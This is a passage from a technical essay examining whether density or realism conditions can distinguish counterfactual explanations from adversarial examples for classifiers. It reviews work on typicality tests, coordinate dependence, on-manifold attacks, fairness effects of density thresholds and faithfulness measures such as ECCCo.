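The second problem would remain even with a perfect estimator. In a standard Gaussian with 1,000 dimensions, log-density falls by half the squared distance from the centre. That squared distance averages 1,000 across samples, so log-density is about 500 nats higher at the centre than at a typical sample. Yet samples almost never fall near the centre. They usually lie about 31.6 away from it, and fewer than one in 10²⁰ comes within 25.

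Almost all samples lie in a thin shell away from the centre because the shell's much larger volume outweighs the higher density near the centre. A ball of radius 31.6 has about 10¹⁰² times the volume of a ball of radius 25. The shell is an example of a typical set, the region where log-density is close to its average. If the centre were a uniformly grey image, it would have the highest density of any image, but no sample would ever look like it.

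A rule that requires a density of at least ε sets no maximum, so it accepts the centre. *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2019) proposes a test that also rejects inputs with unusually high density. It compares the average log-likelihood of a batch with the average for the training data and rejects the batch if the difference is too large in either direction.

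For Glow trained on CIFAR-10, the typicality test rejected 42% of batches of two house-number images and every batch of ten, while rejecting about 1% of batches of real photographs. With the clothing model, it rejected only 14% of pairs of handwritten digits but every batch of ten. A counterfactual is a single image, so the weaker small-batch results are the relevant ones. For Glow trained on celebrity faces, even large batches did not help, because CIFAR-10 photographs had almost the same likelihoods as the faces. In Javid and colleagues' comparison, the typicality test had an average AUROC of 0.701, although it used a different kind of generative model from the diffusion scores.

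Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem criticise the test because very different images can have similar likelihoods. For the Gaussian, shrinking every coordinate of a typical sample by 10% raises its log-density by about 95 nats. Moving a single coordinate from 0 to 13.8, a value that practically never occurs, then returns the log-density to its original level. The resulting point passes both a minimum-density test and a typicality test. In an image, slight blurring or greying could similarly offset the drop in density from an unrealistic detail elsewhere.

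### Density depends on the coordinates

Suppose x is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1, so its density is 1 everywhere in that range. If we record the same quantity as y = x², the density of y is 1/(2x), because squaring crowds small values together and spreads large ones apart. This density is 5 at x = 0.1 and about 0.56 at x = 0.9, so two values with the same density in x differ ninefold in y.

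With ε at 1, every value passes in x, but only values up to 0.5 pass in y. Setting ε at the median density, as some counterfactual methods do, does not help, because the median density is 1 in both x and y. Choices between scales like x and y are common in practice. When a bank records income in pounds, the density might be the same at £20,000 and £100,000. If the bank records the logarithm of income instead, the density is five times as high for the applicant who earns £100,000.

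Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, turn this into a general argument. They start from the principle that whether a case is abnormal should not depend on how someone records it, provided the record loses no information. Density breaks this principle because a change of coordinates divides the density at each point by how much it stretches the volume there, as with the volume factor in a normalizing flow.

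Stretching can give the points almost any densities. Le Lan and Dinh prove that changing a single coordinate is enough. Stretching can make the density uniform, so that no point stands out, or reverse how normal and abnormal points rank by density. They also prove that one can swap the densities of two points without changing the overall distribution. Training a model to map data onto a standard Gaussian therefore does not determine the densities of individual points.

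In one of their examples, which uses ordinary colour values, nearly all the pixels in an image are close to black and about one in a thousand is white. People would pick out the white pixels as unusual, but the white values occupy a thousandth of the volume of the near-black values, so both have a density of about 0.001. A density test instead picks out a particular dark grey, which has a density of 0.0001 and is hard to see among the black.

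Le Lan and Dinh acknowledge that nobody normally chooses coordinates to mislead a density test, and pixel values may work tolerably well for many images. They show only that density is not enough by itself, because the choice of coordinates depends on an assumption about which differences matter. This also applies to methods that measure density over an autoencoder's latent codes, since using another autoencoder could change how the same images rank.

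Dividing by a second density removes the dependence on coordinates, because the stretching factor appears in both and cancels. Tan and colleagues' comparison of real data with artificial noise and Zhang and colleagues' comparison with a local model are both ratios of this kind. The user has to choose the second density, which means guessing what unrealistic inputs look like. Le Lan and Dinh prefer this approach because the assumption is at least explicit.

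### Does comparing with the original help?

Vaeth and colleagues solve some of these problems by scoring each altered image against its original instead of using a fixed threshold. A change of units multiplies both densities by the same factor, which cancels in the comparison. An altered photograph also shares most of its content with the original, so a busy background counts less against it than in a comparison with other photographs.

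Comparing an altered version's density with the original's does not remove the effect of a change of coordinates that stretches some regions more than others. An original at x = 0.1 and an altered version at x = 0.9 are equally dense in x, but in y the altered version is nine times less dense. The comparison also does not correct for the higher densities that simpler inputs tend to receive. A blurred copy of a face always scores higher than the original, and the shrunken Gaussian sample with one impossible coordinate scores the same as its original. Counterfactuals that score as more likely than their source photographs, as Vaeth and colleagues' celebrity images did, may just be smoother. The standard also varies from case to case, because an altered version needs less density to match an unusual original than an ordinary one.

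Blurred copies of the originals would make a useful control. If they score as well as the counterfactuals, a good score is weak evidence of realism. A two-sided limit on the change in likelihood would catch the heavier blurring, but it would miss an unrealistic change in one part of an image if a small gain in likelihood elsewhere offset it. An attacker can also search for an input that fools the classifier while keeping its estimated density above a density test's threshold.

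## Can a realistic input be adversarial, or an unlikely one still explain?

Even if researchers knew the exact density of real inputs, classifying inputs by density could still misplace two kinds: inputs from dense regions that the classifier mislabels, and inputs from sparse regions that reveal something true about the classifier. The first kind is hard to check for in photographs because nobody knows their density, so the cleanest test uses artificial data.

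### Errors where the data are dense

In *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) trained a network to classify points by which of two concentric spheres they lie on. The spheres are in a 500-dimensional space and have radii of 1 and 1.3. Half of the data lie on each sphere, and no point is ambiguous. The network had two hidden layers, and after training on 50 million points it made no mistakes on 20 million new ones.

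They then ran what they call a manifold attack. Each step moves a point in the direction that most increases the classifier's error, then rescales it back onto its sphere. The point therefore keeps its true label and stays as probable as any other on that sphere. The attack still found errors. The nearest error to a random point on the inner sphere was on average only 0.18 away, whereas the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart.

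A simpler network shows how a classifier can be almost perfect and still have an error close to every input. Its decision boundary is an ellipsoid,

α₁z₁² + α₂z₂² + … + α₅₀₀z₅₀₀² = 1

where z is a rotated copy of the input. On the inner sphere the squares add up to 1, so the left-hand side is a weighted average of the coefficients α. The network classifies every point correctly only if all 500 coefficients lie between 0.59 (which is 1/1.3²) and 1. After training on a million points, more than 300 of them lay outside that range, yet Gilmer and colleagues estimated an error rate below one in ten billion. An ordinary point spreads its weight over all the coordinates, so the wrong coefficients average out. An attack shifts the weight onto coordinates whose coefficients are too large. When they trained the same network on 50 million points, every coefficient came out right and there were no adversarial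 examples left to find.

Gilmer and colleagues also prove that errors on a sphere cannot stay far from typical points, whatever the classifier. The arrangement that keeps them farthest away gathers them in a cap around one pole. But almost all of a high-dimensional sphere's surface lies near the equator, so even a small cap reaches nearly that far. If the classifier mislabels a share μ of the n-dimensional sphere, the average distance to the nearest error is at most about

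Φ⁻¹(1 − μ) / √n

where Φ⁻¹(1 − μ) is the number of standard deviations above the mean that cuts off the top share μ of a normal distribution. In 500 dimensions, an error rate of 1% gives a distance of about 0.10. Doubling the distance requires an error rate of about two in a million.

They conclude that, on this data, there is "no hope of finding some identifying characteristic of an adversarial example". Density, for example, can't identify one here. By Vaeth and colleagues' definition, the errors on the inner sphere are counterfactual explanations, because they are close to the original, receive the other label and are as probable as the original. The nearest genuine member of the other class is 0.3 away, straight outwards, so if the user allows a distance of 0.2, a typical inner point has many counterfactuals, all of which are misclassified.

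Density even ranks the two kinds of input in the wrong order. The outer sphere has 1.3⁴⁹⁹ times the surface area of the inner one but holds the same share of the data, so its density is about 131 nats lower. Scored against the original in extra bits per dimension, as Vaeth and colleagues score their photographs, the error costs nothing and the genuine member of the other class costs 0.38. (Density within the target class would reject these errors, since no member of that class lies on the inner sphere.)

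The theorem constrains errors much less on real data, which are not shaped like spheres. Handwritten digits vary mostly along a few directions, so a classifier's errors could all lie at the far end of one of them. Gilmer and colleagues constructed such a set of errors, which covers 1% of the digits and lies an average distance of 6.59 from them. An ordinary network that mislabelled 0.7% of the digits had errors only 1.3 away. Geometry does not force errors to be that close, so better training could move them farther away.

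Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are Adversarial Examples Inevitable?*, prove a similar result for any classes spread over a sphere, which may overlap. Take a class whose label covers at most half of the sphere. With a probability of at least

1 − V · √(π/8) · exp(−(n − 1)ε²/2)

the classifier mislabels a random member of that class, or gives a different label to some point within a distance ε of it. (Their ε is a distance, not a density threshold.) V is the class's peak density divided by the density it would have if it covered the sphere evenly. With 500 dimensions and a distance of 0.2, the guarantee covers 97% of the class when V is 1,000. When V is 100,000 it covers nothing. Images of one class are probably concentrated far more than that, so the result mainly concerns data that fill their space, where an attack has few sparse regions to move into.

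### A classifier without such errors

In *Sufficient Conditions for Idealised Models to Have No Adversarial Examples*, Gal and Smith (2018) reply to the spheres study. They argue that the network is at fault and that the right kind of classifier would have no adversarial examples in dense regions. They use Bayesian neural networks, which average the predictions of many networks that all fit the training data. Far from the data these predictions differ, so their average is highly uncertain.

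The proof needs two conditions. First, the classifier's output must not change under any transformation that preserves the label. On the spheres, those transformations are rotations, so a network that meets this condition needs only one training point per sphere, because if it classifies that point correctly, it classifies the whole sphere correctly. Second, the classifier's uncertainty must rise quickly enough away from the training points and their transformed copies.

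Because its output is continuous, the classifier stays confident and correct in a small region around each training point or copy. By the second condition, it is unsure everywhere outside those regions. Every input is therefore classified either correctly or without confidence, and neither case is an adversarial example by Gal and Smith's definition.

The theorem also assumes that no training input has two possible labels and that the network classifies all training inputs with complete certainty. For the network to accept all realistic inputs, the training data and their transformed copies must together cover everything the data distribution can produce. Gal and Smith acknowledge that the right transformations are very hard to specify for real data and that they have not proved such a network exists.

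In dense regions, the theorem depends mostly on its first condition. A classifier that is right about every realistic variation of its training data has, by assumption, no errors among realistic inputs. The theorem therefore describes a classifier for which density would correctly separate adversarial examples from counterfactual explanations. It gives no reason to think the classifiers people want explained are like that, and the network trained on 50 million points from the spheres was not.

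Gal and Smith's experiments mostly test the second condition. They made artificial digits whose density they could calculate, and found that density fell on average as a standard attack altered the images. On the same digits, with each pixel allowed to change by 0.1, a stronger attack changed 52% of a standard network's answers, while random noise of the same size changed 3%. For a close approximation to a Bayesian network, the figures were 14% and 10%, so the attack did little better than noise. But the attack could leave the manifold, so this result is only weak evidence about errors on it.

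### Attacks that stay among realistic images

Some researchers see errors on the data manifold as ordinary generalisation errors. Misclassifying an input that the data distribution could have produced is the same kind of mistake that a test set measures, except that a search found the input. On this view, the usual adversarial examples lie off the manifold and are a separate problem that needs a different solution.

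Xiao, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Adversarial Robustness Against On-manifold Adversarial Examples*, ran experiments bearing on both parts of this view. Their on-manifold attack searches the latent codes of a generative model that takes the class as an extra input, so that a picture of a seven should remain a seven. They compared it with an ordinary pixel attack on three kinds of classifier: one with standard training, one also trained against pixel attacks and one also trained against on-manifold attacks. The table gives their accuracy.

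| Images | Training | No attack | Pixel attack | On-manifold attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | Standard | 98.8% | 3.9% | 10.7% |
| | With pixel attacks | 98.7% | 95.5% | 15.5% |
| | With on-manifold attacks | 98.6% | 2.1% | 96.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | Standard | 91.8% | 5.4% | 3.4% |
| | With pixel attacks | 80.7% | 50.2% | 8.5% |
| | With on-manifold attacks | 78.9% | 3.2% | 26.7% |
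| ImageNet | Standard | 74.7% | 0.0% | 0.3% |
| | With pixel attacks | 73.3% | 38.9% | 7.2% |
| | With on-manifold attacks | 78.1% | 0.0% | 27.5% |

The two problems seem separate, since training against one attack gave little protection from the other, and almost none on the digits. The evidence that on-manifold errors are ordinary errors is weaker. If they were, training on them should make a classifier more accurate on unaltered images. Xiao and colleagues cite earlier work that found such an improvement, and their own ImageNet classifier gained more than three percentage points. But accuracy barely changed on the digits and fell by 13 points on CIFAR-10, perhaps because the generated CIFAR-10 images were not realistic enough to learn from.

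Xiao and colleagues conclude that on-manifold attacks succeed more often than off-manifold ones. For classifiers with standard training, their table shows this only on CIFAR-10, and by two points. The attacks also had different limits, because a small change to a latent code can greatly change many pixels. It is safer to conclude that realistic-looking changes can reduce an accurate classifier's accuracy to nearly zero. This result also depends on the generative model, since if the model was supposed to draw a seven, a picture that no longer looks like one still counts as a successful attack.

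A second comparison gave both attacks the same limit on distance. Xiao and colleagues computed the directions in which CIFAR-10 images of each class vary most and least, and limited each attack to 500 of the 3,072. Accuracy fell from 92% to 12% when the attack used the directions of greatest variation, and to 22% when it used those of least variation. Shamir and colleagues found that attacks along the manifold of CIFAR-10 photographs had to move an image about six times as far as unrestricted ones, which seems to contradict this result. But their manifold was curved and had 128 dimensions, while Xiao and colleagues' 500 straight directions also span many images that look nothing like a photograph. Many of the successful attacks along those directions may therefore have been off the curved manifold.

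Attackers now use the same generative models as the people who make counterfactuals. *Discovering Natural Transformation Vulnerabilities in Black-Box Vision Models* (2026) describes several such attacks. One, AdvDiff, guides a diffusion model with the classifier's gradient, much as XAIDIFF does to produce explanations. Another, NatADiff, steers the image towards the region where the true class and the wrong class meet.

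*Systematic Discovery of Semantic Attacks in Online Map Construction through Conditional Diffusion* (2026) presents MIRAGE, an attack on a system that maps roads from a car's sensors. MIRAGE searches the latent space of a diffusion model trained on driving scenes, and it suppressed 58% of road-boundary detections. Two AI models judged 80% to 84% of its images realistic, compared with 96% to 98% of unaltered scenes and 28% to 52% of scenes with adversarial pixel noise. A realism test that rejected most of the noisy scenes would probably still accept most of MIRAGE's images.

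### When a realistic change works on only one network

The search for the nearest realistic counterfactual can find the same errors by accident. Bender, Herrmann and colleagues (2025) argue in *Towards Desiderata-Driven Design of Visual Counterfactual Explainers* that most methods for images have this problem. A classifier's score changes broadly and meaningfully as a face stops smiling, but it also has small local dips and bumps, including along the manifold. A method that looks for the smallest realistic change tends to stop in the first dip that crosses the decision boundary.

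Suppose a path of realistic faces runs from a broad smile at 0 to a serious expression at 1. The classifier's score for "smiling" falls steadily and crosses zero at 0.5, except for a narrow dip below zero at 0.1. The smallest change that changes the classification ends at 0.1, where the person is still smiling. Every face on the path is realistic, so a density condition cannot rule out that result.

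Bender and colleagues' smooth counterfactual explorer (SCE) trains a second network to imitate the classifier and follows that network's gradient. They build the second network from smoother components and train it on attacked and blended images with softened labels, so that it reproduces the broad changes in the classifier's score without most of the dips. A diffusion model keeps the search near realistic images. SCE also restores parts of the image that do not need to change, and makes each new counterfactual differ from the previous ones. The search still ends when the original classifier's score passes a set level, so it could in principle stop in a dip in that score.

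The non-adversarial rate is meant to detect adversarial results. Calculating it involves training another imitation of the classifier from different random starting weights, then showing it every altered image that changed the original classifier's answer. The rate is the share of those images that also change the imitation's answer. The reasoning is that a quirk of one network's weights is unlikely to recur in another, while a change to features both networks have learned should affect both.

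The table compares SCE with ACE, DiME and FastDiME, a faster version of DiME. It gives each method's non-adversarial rate, with the share of attempts that changed the classifier's answer in brackets.

| Images and task | ACE | DiME | FastDiME | SCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces, smile | 98% (99%) | 91% (100%) | 78% (100%) | 93% (81%) |
| Faces, blond hair | 80% (51%) | 64% (92%) | 52% (75%) | 98% (91%) |
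| Faces, smile, with a misleading tag | 56% (34%) | 12% (89%) | 15% (58%) | 100% (94%) |
| Artificial squares | 100% (3%) | 28% (32%) | 37% (24%) | 96% (100%) |
| Tissue samples, tumour | 29% (57%) | 45% (93%) | 60% (78%) | 100% (53%) |

In the third row, a copyright-style tag in the corner was correlated with smiling in the training data. DiME changed the answer for 89% of those faces, but only about one in eight of its changes also worked on the imitation. SCE has the highest rate in three of the five rows. In the squares row, ACE's perfect rate covers only the 3% of attempts that changed the answer.

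The low rates do not show that the failures lie on the manifold, because all four methods only approximate it and may let through some faint off-manifold noise. Bender and colleagues also removed SCE's components one at a time, testing only on the artificial squares. Without the diffusion model, the non-adversarial rate fell from 96% to 41%, which supports the link between realism and genuine change. Without smoothing, the search changed the answer in only 2% of attempts, too few for the 50% non-adversarial rate to mean much. Smoothing was therefore essential for finding counterfactuals on this data, but the experiment cannot show how many realistic adversarial examples it prevents.

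Transfer between networks is also an imperfect test. Szegedy and colleagues' distortions fooled networks trained on different images, which Ilyas and colleagues attribute to faint patterns that do predict the label. A change that exploits such a pattern would transfer and so pass as non-adversarial, even if no person could see it.

*Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models* (Bender, Kunz and colleagues, 2026) uses the same rate and makes the same criticism of it. Its method, DiDAE, changes one component of how a foundation model (a large pretrained network that serves as a basis for many tasks) represents an image, such as hair colour, and uses a diffusion model to draw the result. SCE has a higher non-adversarial rate than DiDAE on faces (97% against 83%), tissue samples (79% against 62%) and squares (93% against 84%). But on faces, SCE often achieves this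 by adding masks and textures that no longer look like part of a real face. The rate cannot detect unrealistic changes that fool every network trained on the same data.

They therefore give more weight to whether counterfactuals help repair a classifier that relies on a misleading cue. They add counterfactuals that changed only the cue to the training data, with the original label, and measure the share of the classifier's errors that retraining removes. DiDAE removed 36% on faces and 35% on tissue samples, against 23% and 22% for SCE, although its tissue results varied widely between runs. SCE did better on the squares, with 91% against 77%. This measure has the advantage of being based on accuracy on real images, but it scores a whole set of counterfactuals, so it cannot show whether a single image is an adversarial example or a counterfactual explanation.

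### Unlikely inputs that reveal something

An unrealistic image can still be informative, as with SCE's painted faces. In the 2025 paper, Bender and colleagues report that SCE found two ways to make a classifier stop detecting a smile. One covered the smile with heavy make-up, and the other outlined the face in black and left the smile unchanged. They present this as a strength because it reveals more than one of the classifier's strategies. The 2026 paper treats similar changes to faces as a defect. Both readings are reasonable, since people rarely have black outlines around their faces, but a classifier that stops detecting a smile when one appears is responding to something other than the mouth.

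Bender and colleagues argue in the earlier paper that a poor image is worth more than a good one if only the poor one correctly reveals the features a classifier uses. In an example from the later paper, Bender and colleagues examined a classifier that distinguishes freight cars from passenger cars on railways, and looked for components that changed its answer when altered. One component represented a view down a receding track. The edited pictures often contained no railway car, and the classifier labelled the empty track a freight car.

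A picture without a car is very unlikely in a collection of freight and passenger cars, so a density condition based on that collection would reject it. Yet such a picture revealed that the classifier relied on the track, a shortcut nobody had reported. Retraining the classifier to ignore the track raised its average accuracy across groups of images, with and without tracks, from 96.4% to 97.2%, which removed about a fifth of the remaining error. However, the test set contained only 45 cars with tracks, and the original classifier had mislabelled two of them.

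Someone debugging a classifier can learn from a picture of an empty track, even if such pictures are rare in the data. Requiring a counterfactual to resemble common data is easier to justify for a loan applicant, who needs an option that a person could take up. But this requirement can wrongly reject an applicant profile as impossible when it is only rare.

### People in sparse regions

*Longitudinal Counterfactuals* (2024) warns that if a model uses ethnicity as an input, density may be higher for the ethnic majority, "leading to worse explanations for ethnic minorities".

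To see how large the effect could be, suppose that 98% of a bank's approved applicants belong to one group and 2% to another, and that the bank records group membership. Ten other features follow the same bell-shaped distribution in both groups, so the groups differ only in size. The density at the centre of the small group is then one forty-ninth of that at the centre of the large one, a difference of 3.9 nats in log density.

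Some counterfactual methods set the threshold at the median density of approved applicants. With this threshold, about 51% of approved applicants in the large group pass, but fewer than 0.2% in the small group do. The rule rejects the rest as too unlikely to serve as examples, even though they are real people whom the bank approved.

The threshold also changes which counterfactuals rejected applicants see. A counterfactual can lie up to 3.1 standard deviations from the centre of the group's approved applicants in the large group, but only 1.3 in the small group. If two applicants start six standard deviations from their group's centre and move straight towards it, the one in the large group has to move 2.9 and the one in the small group 4.7. The applicant in the small group appears to need 60% more change, although the bank approves the same profiles in both groups. If the small group made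 up less than about 0.9% of approved applicants, its members would have no counterfactual unless they changed group.

This example isolates the effect of the threshold, but real groups often start from unequal positions. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) describes a study of credit and reoffending predictions in which some demographic groups had to change more features, and by larger amounts, to get the same result. A density threshold could add to that burden, or hide it from measurement by leaving some people without a counterfactual.

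Audits can avoid this second problem by counting everyone. *Does Predictive Fairness Imply Recourse Fairness?* (2026) compares the changes that privileged and unprivileged groups need, and its methods found a valid counterfactual for every person, so no missing cases distort the comparison. It also measures distance from the data manifold separately from the effort a person would have to make. *FACEGroup* (Fragkathoulas et al., 2024) looks for a small set of counterfactuals that serves as many members of a group as possible within a given limit on how much they must change. Counting the people such a set serves with and without a density threshold would show whom the threshold excludes.

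One fix is to measure density within each group, which would give both groups in the example the same options. But the bank would have to use group membership and estimate a separate density from far fewer records, and this wouldn't help someone who is unusual in a way the recorded groups don't capture. A high density also doesn't show that the applicant can make the change. *Longitudinal Counterfactuals* points out that density helps to confirm only that a counterfactual could be some observed person, whereas an applicant needs to know whether they could become that person.

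## Does a realistic counterfactual still explain the classifier?

A counterfactual explanation should show what a particular classifier's decision depended on. A density condition pulls the counterfactual towards typical members of the target class, but what is typical depends on the data, not the classifier. If the pull is strong enough, the search returns the same example regardless of the classifier.

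### When the classifier drops out

Artelt and Hammer proved that this happens for every classifier that makes no errors. Their plausible counterfactual is the nearest input x′ that meets a label condition, h(x′) = t, and a density condition, p(x′, t) ≥ δ, where h is the classifier. The proof has four steps:

1. A classifier can avoid all errors only if the classes do not overlap. Where two classes both had positive density, any label would sometimes be wrong.
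2. If x′ meets the density condition, p(x′, t) is above zero, so x′ can only belong to class t.
3. An error-free classifier gives members of t the label t, so h(x′) = t.
4. Every input that meets the density condition therefore also meets the label condition. Deleting the label condition changes nothing, and the remaining problem does not contain h.

(Strictly, the classifier has to be right at every point of positive density. One with an error rate of zero could still be wrong on a set of inputs that has probability zero, like the rational numbers in Szegedy and colleagues' analogy.)

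Real classes overlap and real classifiers make errors, so Artelt and Hammer also proved a local version. It requires a classifier to correctly label the original and, for each other class, the closest point where that class's density reaches δ. All classifiers that do this give the original the same counterfactuals.

Even a poor classifier can meet this condition. In the toy data, moving the boundary from 0 to 0.7 left the class-based counterfactual at s = −0.6. If the classifier uses only s, any boundary between −0.6 and 1 gives the same result. With the boundary at 0.95, the classifier would mislabel 40% of the first class, yet its counterfactual would be the same as the best possible classifier's. The boundary affects the counterfactual only if it cuts into the dense part of the second class.

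This would explain why, in Artelt and Hammer's digits experiment, the counterfactual images for a softmax regression and a decision tree were almost identical with the density constraint but different without it. The two models' median distances from the originals were also similar with the constraint (110.10 and 114.78), but this is weaker evidence because the distances were even closer to each other without it (36.74 and 36.69). On the breast cancer data, the two models' distances with the constraint differed widely, and Artelt and Hammer suggest that the classifiers there often failed the local condition.

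They present the theorem as useful because it shows when a search can leave out the classifier and become simpler, but this is awkward for explanation. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) repeats a principle from work by Adebayo and colleagues in 2018 that if a method gives the same output after someone randomises a model's weights, it explains nothing about that model. Plausible counterfactuals do not fail this badly, because a randomised classifier would mislabel many typical members of the target class and the label condition would matter again. But they can't distinguish between classifiers that all handle typical cases correctly and differ elsewhere, for instance in how easily faint noise makes them misclassify an input.

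Some users want this independence. A loan applicant, for example, may spend a year raising her income while the bank retrains its model. Counterfactuals often stop working after small changes to a model, so *A Probabilistic Consensus-Driven Approach for Robust Counterfactual Explanations* looks for ones on which many models agree. But an engineer who wants to find one model's faults needs counterfactuals that depend on that model.

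### Plausible and faithful counterfactuals

Altmeyer and colleagues call a counterfactual plausible if it follows p(x | t), the distribution of real inputs in the target class, and faithful if it follows p_θ(x | t), the distribution that the classifier, with parameters θ, has learned for that class.

In their example, three methods changed an image of a nine so that a small network would classify it as a seven. The network was more than 90% accurate and had no protection against attacks. Wachter and colleagues' search produced a near-copy of the nine. Schut and colleagues' method, which applies a standard attack until the classifier is confident, produced an image like an adversarial example. REVISE produced a readable seven, but its autoencoder had learned from the data what sevens look like, so the image is not evidence that the classifier had learned this too.

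Altmeyer and colleagues' own method, ECCCo, uses the classifier's scores in place of an autoencoder. Before a classifier outputs probabilities, it computes a raw score fₜ(x), called a logit, for each label t. ECCCo treats the negative logit as an energy, E(x | t) = −fₜ(x). Low energy then means high probability under the classifier's own distribution:

p_θ(x | t) ∝ exp(fₜ(x))

The search minimises

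loss(x′, t) + λ₁ · d(x′, x) + λ₂ · E(x′ | t) + λ₃ · Ω(x′)

The first two terms are the usual prediction loss and distance. The energy term pulls x′ towards inputs that the classifier scores as typical of the target class. Ω penalises uncertainty. It grows with the number of labels that remain plausible for x′ under the classifier, as determined using held-out data. A variant, ECCCo+, searches only along the main directions in which the data vary.

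To measure faithfulness, Altmeyer and colleagues sample from the classifier's distribution. They start at random inputs and repeatedly step towards lower energy, with some added noise. Unfaithfulness is a counterfactual's average distance from these samples, and implausibility is its average distance from real examples of the target class. The table compares ordinary networks with joint energy models, which learn to generate realistic inputs as well as classify them. Lower is better on both measures.

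| Data and model | Measure | Wachter and colleagues | REVISE | ECCCo | ECCCo+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California Housing, ordinary networks | Unfaithfulness | 4.04 | 3.96 | 3.69 | 3.88 |
| | Implausibility | 1.13 | 0.58 | 1.94 | 1.20 |
| California Housing, joint energy models | Unfaithfulness | 1.71 | 1.39 | 1.40 | 1.28 |
| | Implausibility | 0.99 | 0.59 | 0.69 | 0.60 |
| Handwritten digits, ordinary network | Unfaithfulness | 0.247 | 0.248 | 0.243 | 0.246 |
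| | Implausibility | 0.344 | 0.301 | 0.420 | 0.306 |

For ordinary networks, ECCCo gives the most faithful but least plausible counterfactuals. Altmeyer and colleagues consider this correct, because a realistic counterfactual would hide how little these networks have learned about real cases. For the joint energy models, the conflict between faithfulness and plausibility nearly disappears, with REVISE about as faithful as ECCCo and ECCCo+ about as plausible as REVISE.

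Bender and colleagues would not call ECCCo's unrealistic results faithful, because their definition of faithfulness also requires realism. The disagreement is about what an explanation is for. Requiring realism makes sense if an explanation should describe how the classifier treats inputs it will actually receive, but it would leave out some of what the classifier responds to if the explanation should reveal all of it.

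The measurements for the digits are weak evidence either way. Unfaithfulness differs by only 2% between the best and worst methods in the table. Schut and colleagues' method produced a seven that resembled an adversarial example, yet its average implausibility is 0.303, almost the same as REVISE's. The implausibility measure may therefore not match what people see.

Using energy to represent what a classifier has learned also has a problem. A classifier's probabilities depend only on the differences between its logits, so adding the same function g(x) to every logit lowers the energy by g(x) without changing any probability. ECCCo could therefore produce different counterfactuals for two classifiers that assign the same probabilities to every input. *Correcting Flows with Marginal Matching* (2026) cites a related result by Srinivas and Fleuret that one can alter an ordinary classifier's gradients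 arbitrarily without affecting its loss or accuracy. Joint energy models have less of this freedom because their training also fits the energies to the data.

*Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) avoids the problem by using probabilities instead of logits. It defines a network's "perceptual manifold" for a class as the set of all inputs to which the network gives that class a probability above a threshold, usually 90%. It relates the dimension of this set to robustness.

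### The case for an outside generative model

Jeanneret and colleagues give practical reasons for using a separate generative model. Without one, attacking an ordinary image classifier produces noise that people cannot see, so the user learns nothing. Training the classifier to resist attacks would help, but it tends to lower accuracy on ordinary images, which matters in fields such as medicine. An auditor also needs to explain the classifier in use, not a retrained version. ACE therefore filters the attack and leaves the classifier's weights unchanged.

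They add that unrealistic images are hard to interpret. If a search inserts a strange object, the label may have changed either because of the object or because the whole image no longer resembles the training data.

They also tested whether their explanations were true of the classifier. Many counterfactuals that changed "young" to "old" added a frown. When they photographed a person with and without a frown, the classifier's answer changed. Other counterfactuals suggested that the classifier treated high cheekbones and red cheeks as signs of a smile. It labeled an unsmiling person with high cheekbones as smiling, and red make-up made it more confident.

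These tests involved very few photographs, but they could have proved the explanations wrong. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* argues for checks of this kind, and for crediting an explanation in proportion to how many of its predictions about the model's behaviour come true. By that standard, a realistic counterfactual can explain a classifier even though a diffusion model helped generate it.

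Without such a check, it is unclear where a change comes from. *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations* (2026) notes that a generated counterfactual may reflect the classifier's boundary, the generative model's prior over images, or flaws in the search. Its method builds the changes from causal explanations of the classifier's decisions, without generating images.

*Looking in the Mirror* (Chowdhury, Phan and colleagues, 2025) keeps a generator but uses the classifier to determine where the counterfactual lies. Many image classifiers turn an image into a list of features and then apply a linear layer, so the boundary between two classes is flat in feature space. The paper's method, Mirror-CFE, moves the original's features straight across that boundary to their mirror image, where the probabilities of the two classes are swapped. A trained generator turns each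 point along the way into a picture.

An early version of Mirror-CFE also rewarded the generator for keeping its pictures close to the original. Although the generator was trained to produce realistic images, it learned to make adversarial examples by adding invisible noise that changed the label. A later version replaced that reward with one that keeps the ratios of distances between pictures similar to the ratios of distances between their features. Mirror-CFE ties the counterfactual more closely to the classifier than REVISE does, but its generator still learns from real images how the change should look.

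*Diffusion-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations* (2023) also found that using a generative model does not guarantee that an image really changes class. It used a diffusion method to explain several classifiers and evaluated the results with a separate classifier. For most of the classifiers being explained, the method produced adversarial examples that did not belong to the target class. The exception was the only classifier trained to resist attacks, for which about 70% of the images changed class.

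### Readable changes without a generative model

Adversarial training replaces training images with the worst nearby versions that an attack can find, and teaches the classifier to label those correctly. *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?* (Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju, 2023) describes earlier work in which the gradients of classifiers trained this way also highlighted features that people recognise, and researchers could generate rough images of a class by repeatedly following the gradient. So the plain search that returns noise for an ordinary classifier gives readable changes for an adversarially trained one.

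When a plain search without a generative model produces a realistic counterfactual, that realism is evidence about the classifier, because the search reaches a realistic image only if the classifier's gradients lead there. A good generative model, by contrast, can make the counterfactuals of many classifiers look realistic.

In *Are Neural Networks Robust to Gradient-Based Adversaries Also More Explainable?*, a bachelor's thesis at Delft University of Technology, Senthilkumar (2024) tested this on handwritten digits and California Housing. He used ECCCo without its uncertainty term and stopped the search at two points. One was just past the decision boundary, when the target label's probability exceeded 50%, and the other was well beyond it, when the gradient had flattened out or the search had taken 1,000 steps. Attacked accuracy in the table is for a multi-step attack.

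| Data | Training | Accuracy, clean / attacked | Implausibility at the boundary | Implausibility beyond it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | Standard | 98.1% / 0.2% | 0.437 | 0.390 |
| | Weak attacks | 98.3% / 6.2% | 0.416 | 0.262 |
| | Strong attacks | 96.9% / 65.3% | 0.412 | 0.221 |
| California Housing | Standard | 85.7% / 21.7% | 1.673 | 2.358 |
| | Weak attacks | 84.0% / 35.0% | 1.390 | 2.632 |
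| | Strong attacks | 77.1% / 64.7% | 1.196 | 2.762 |

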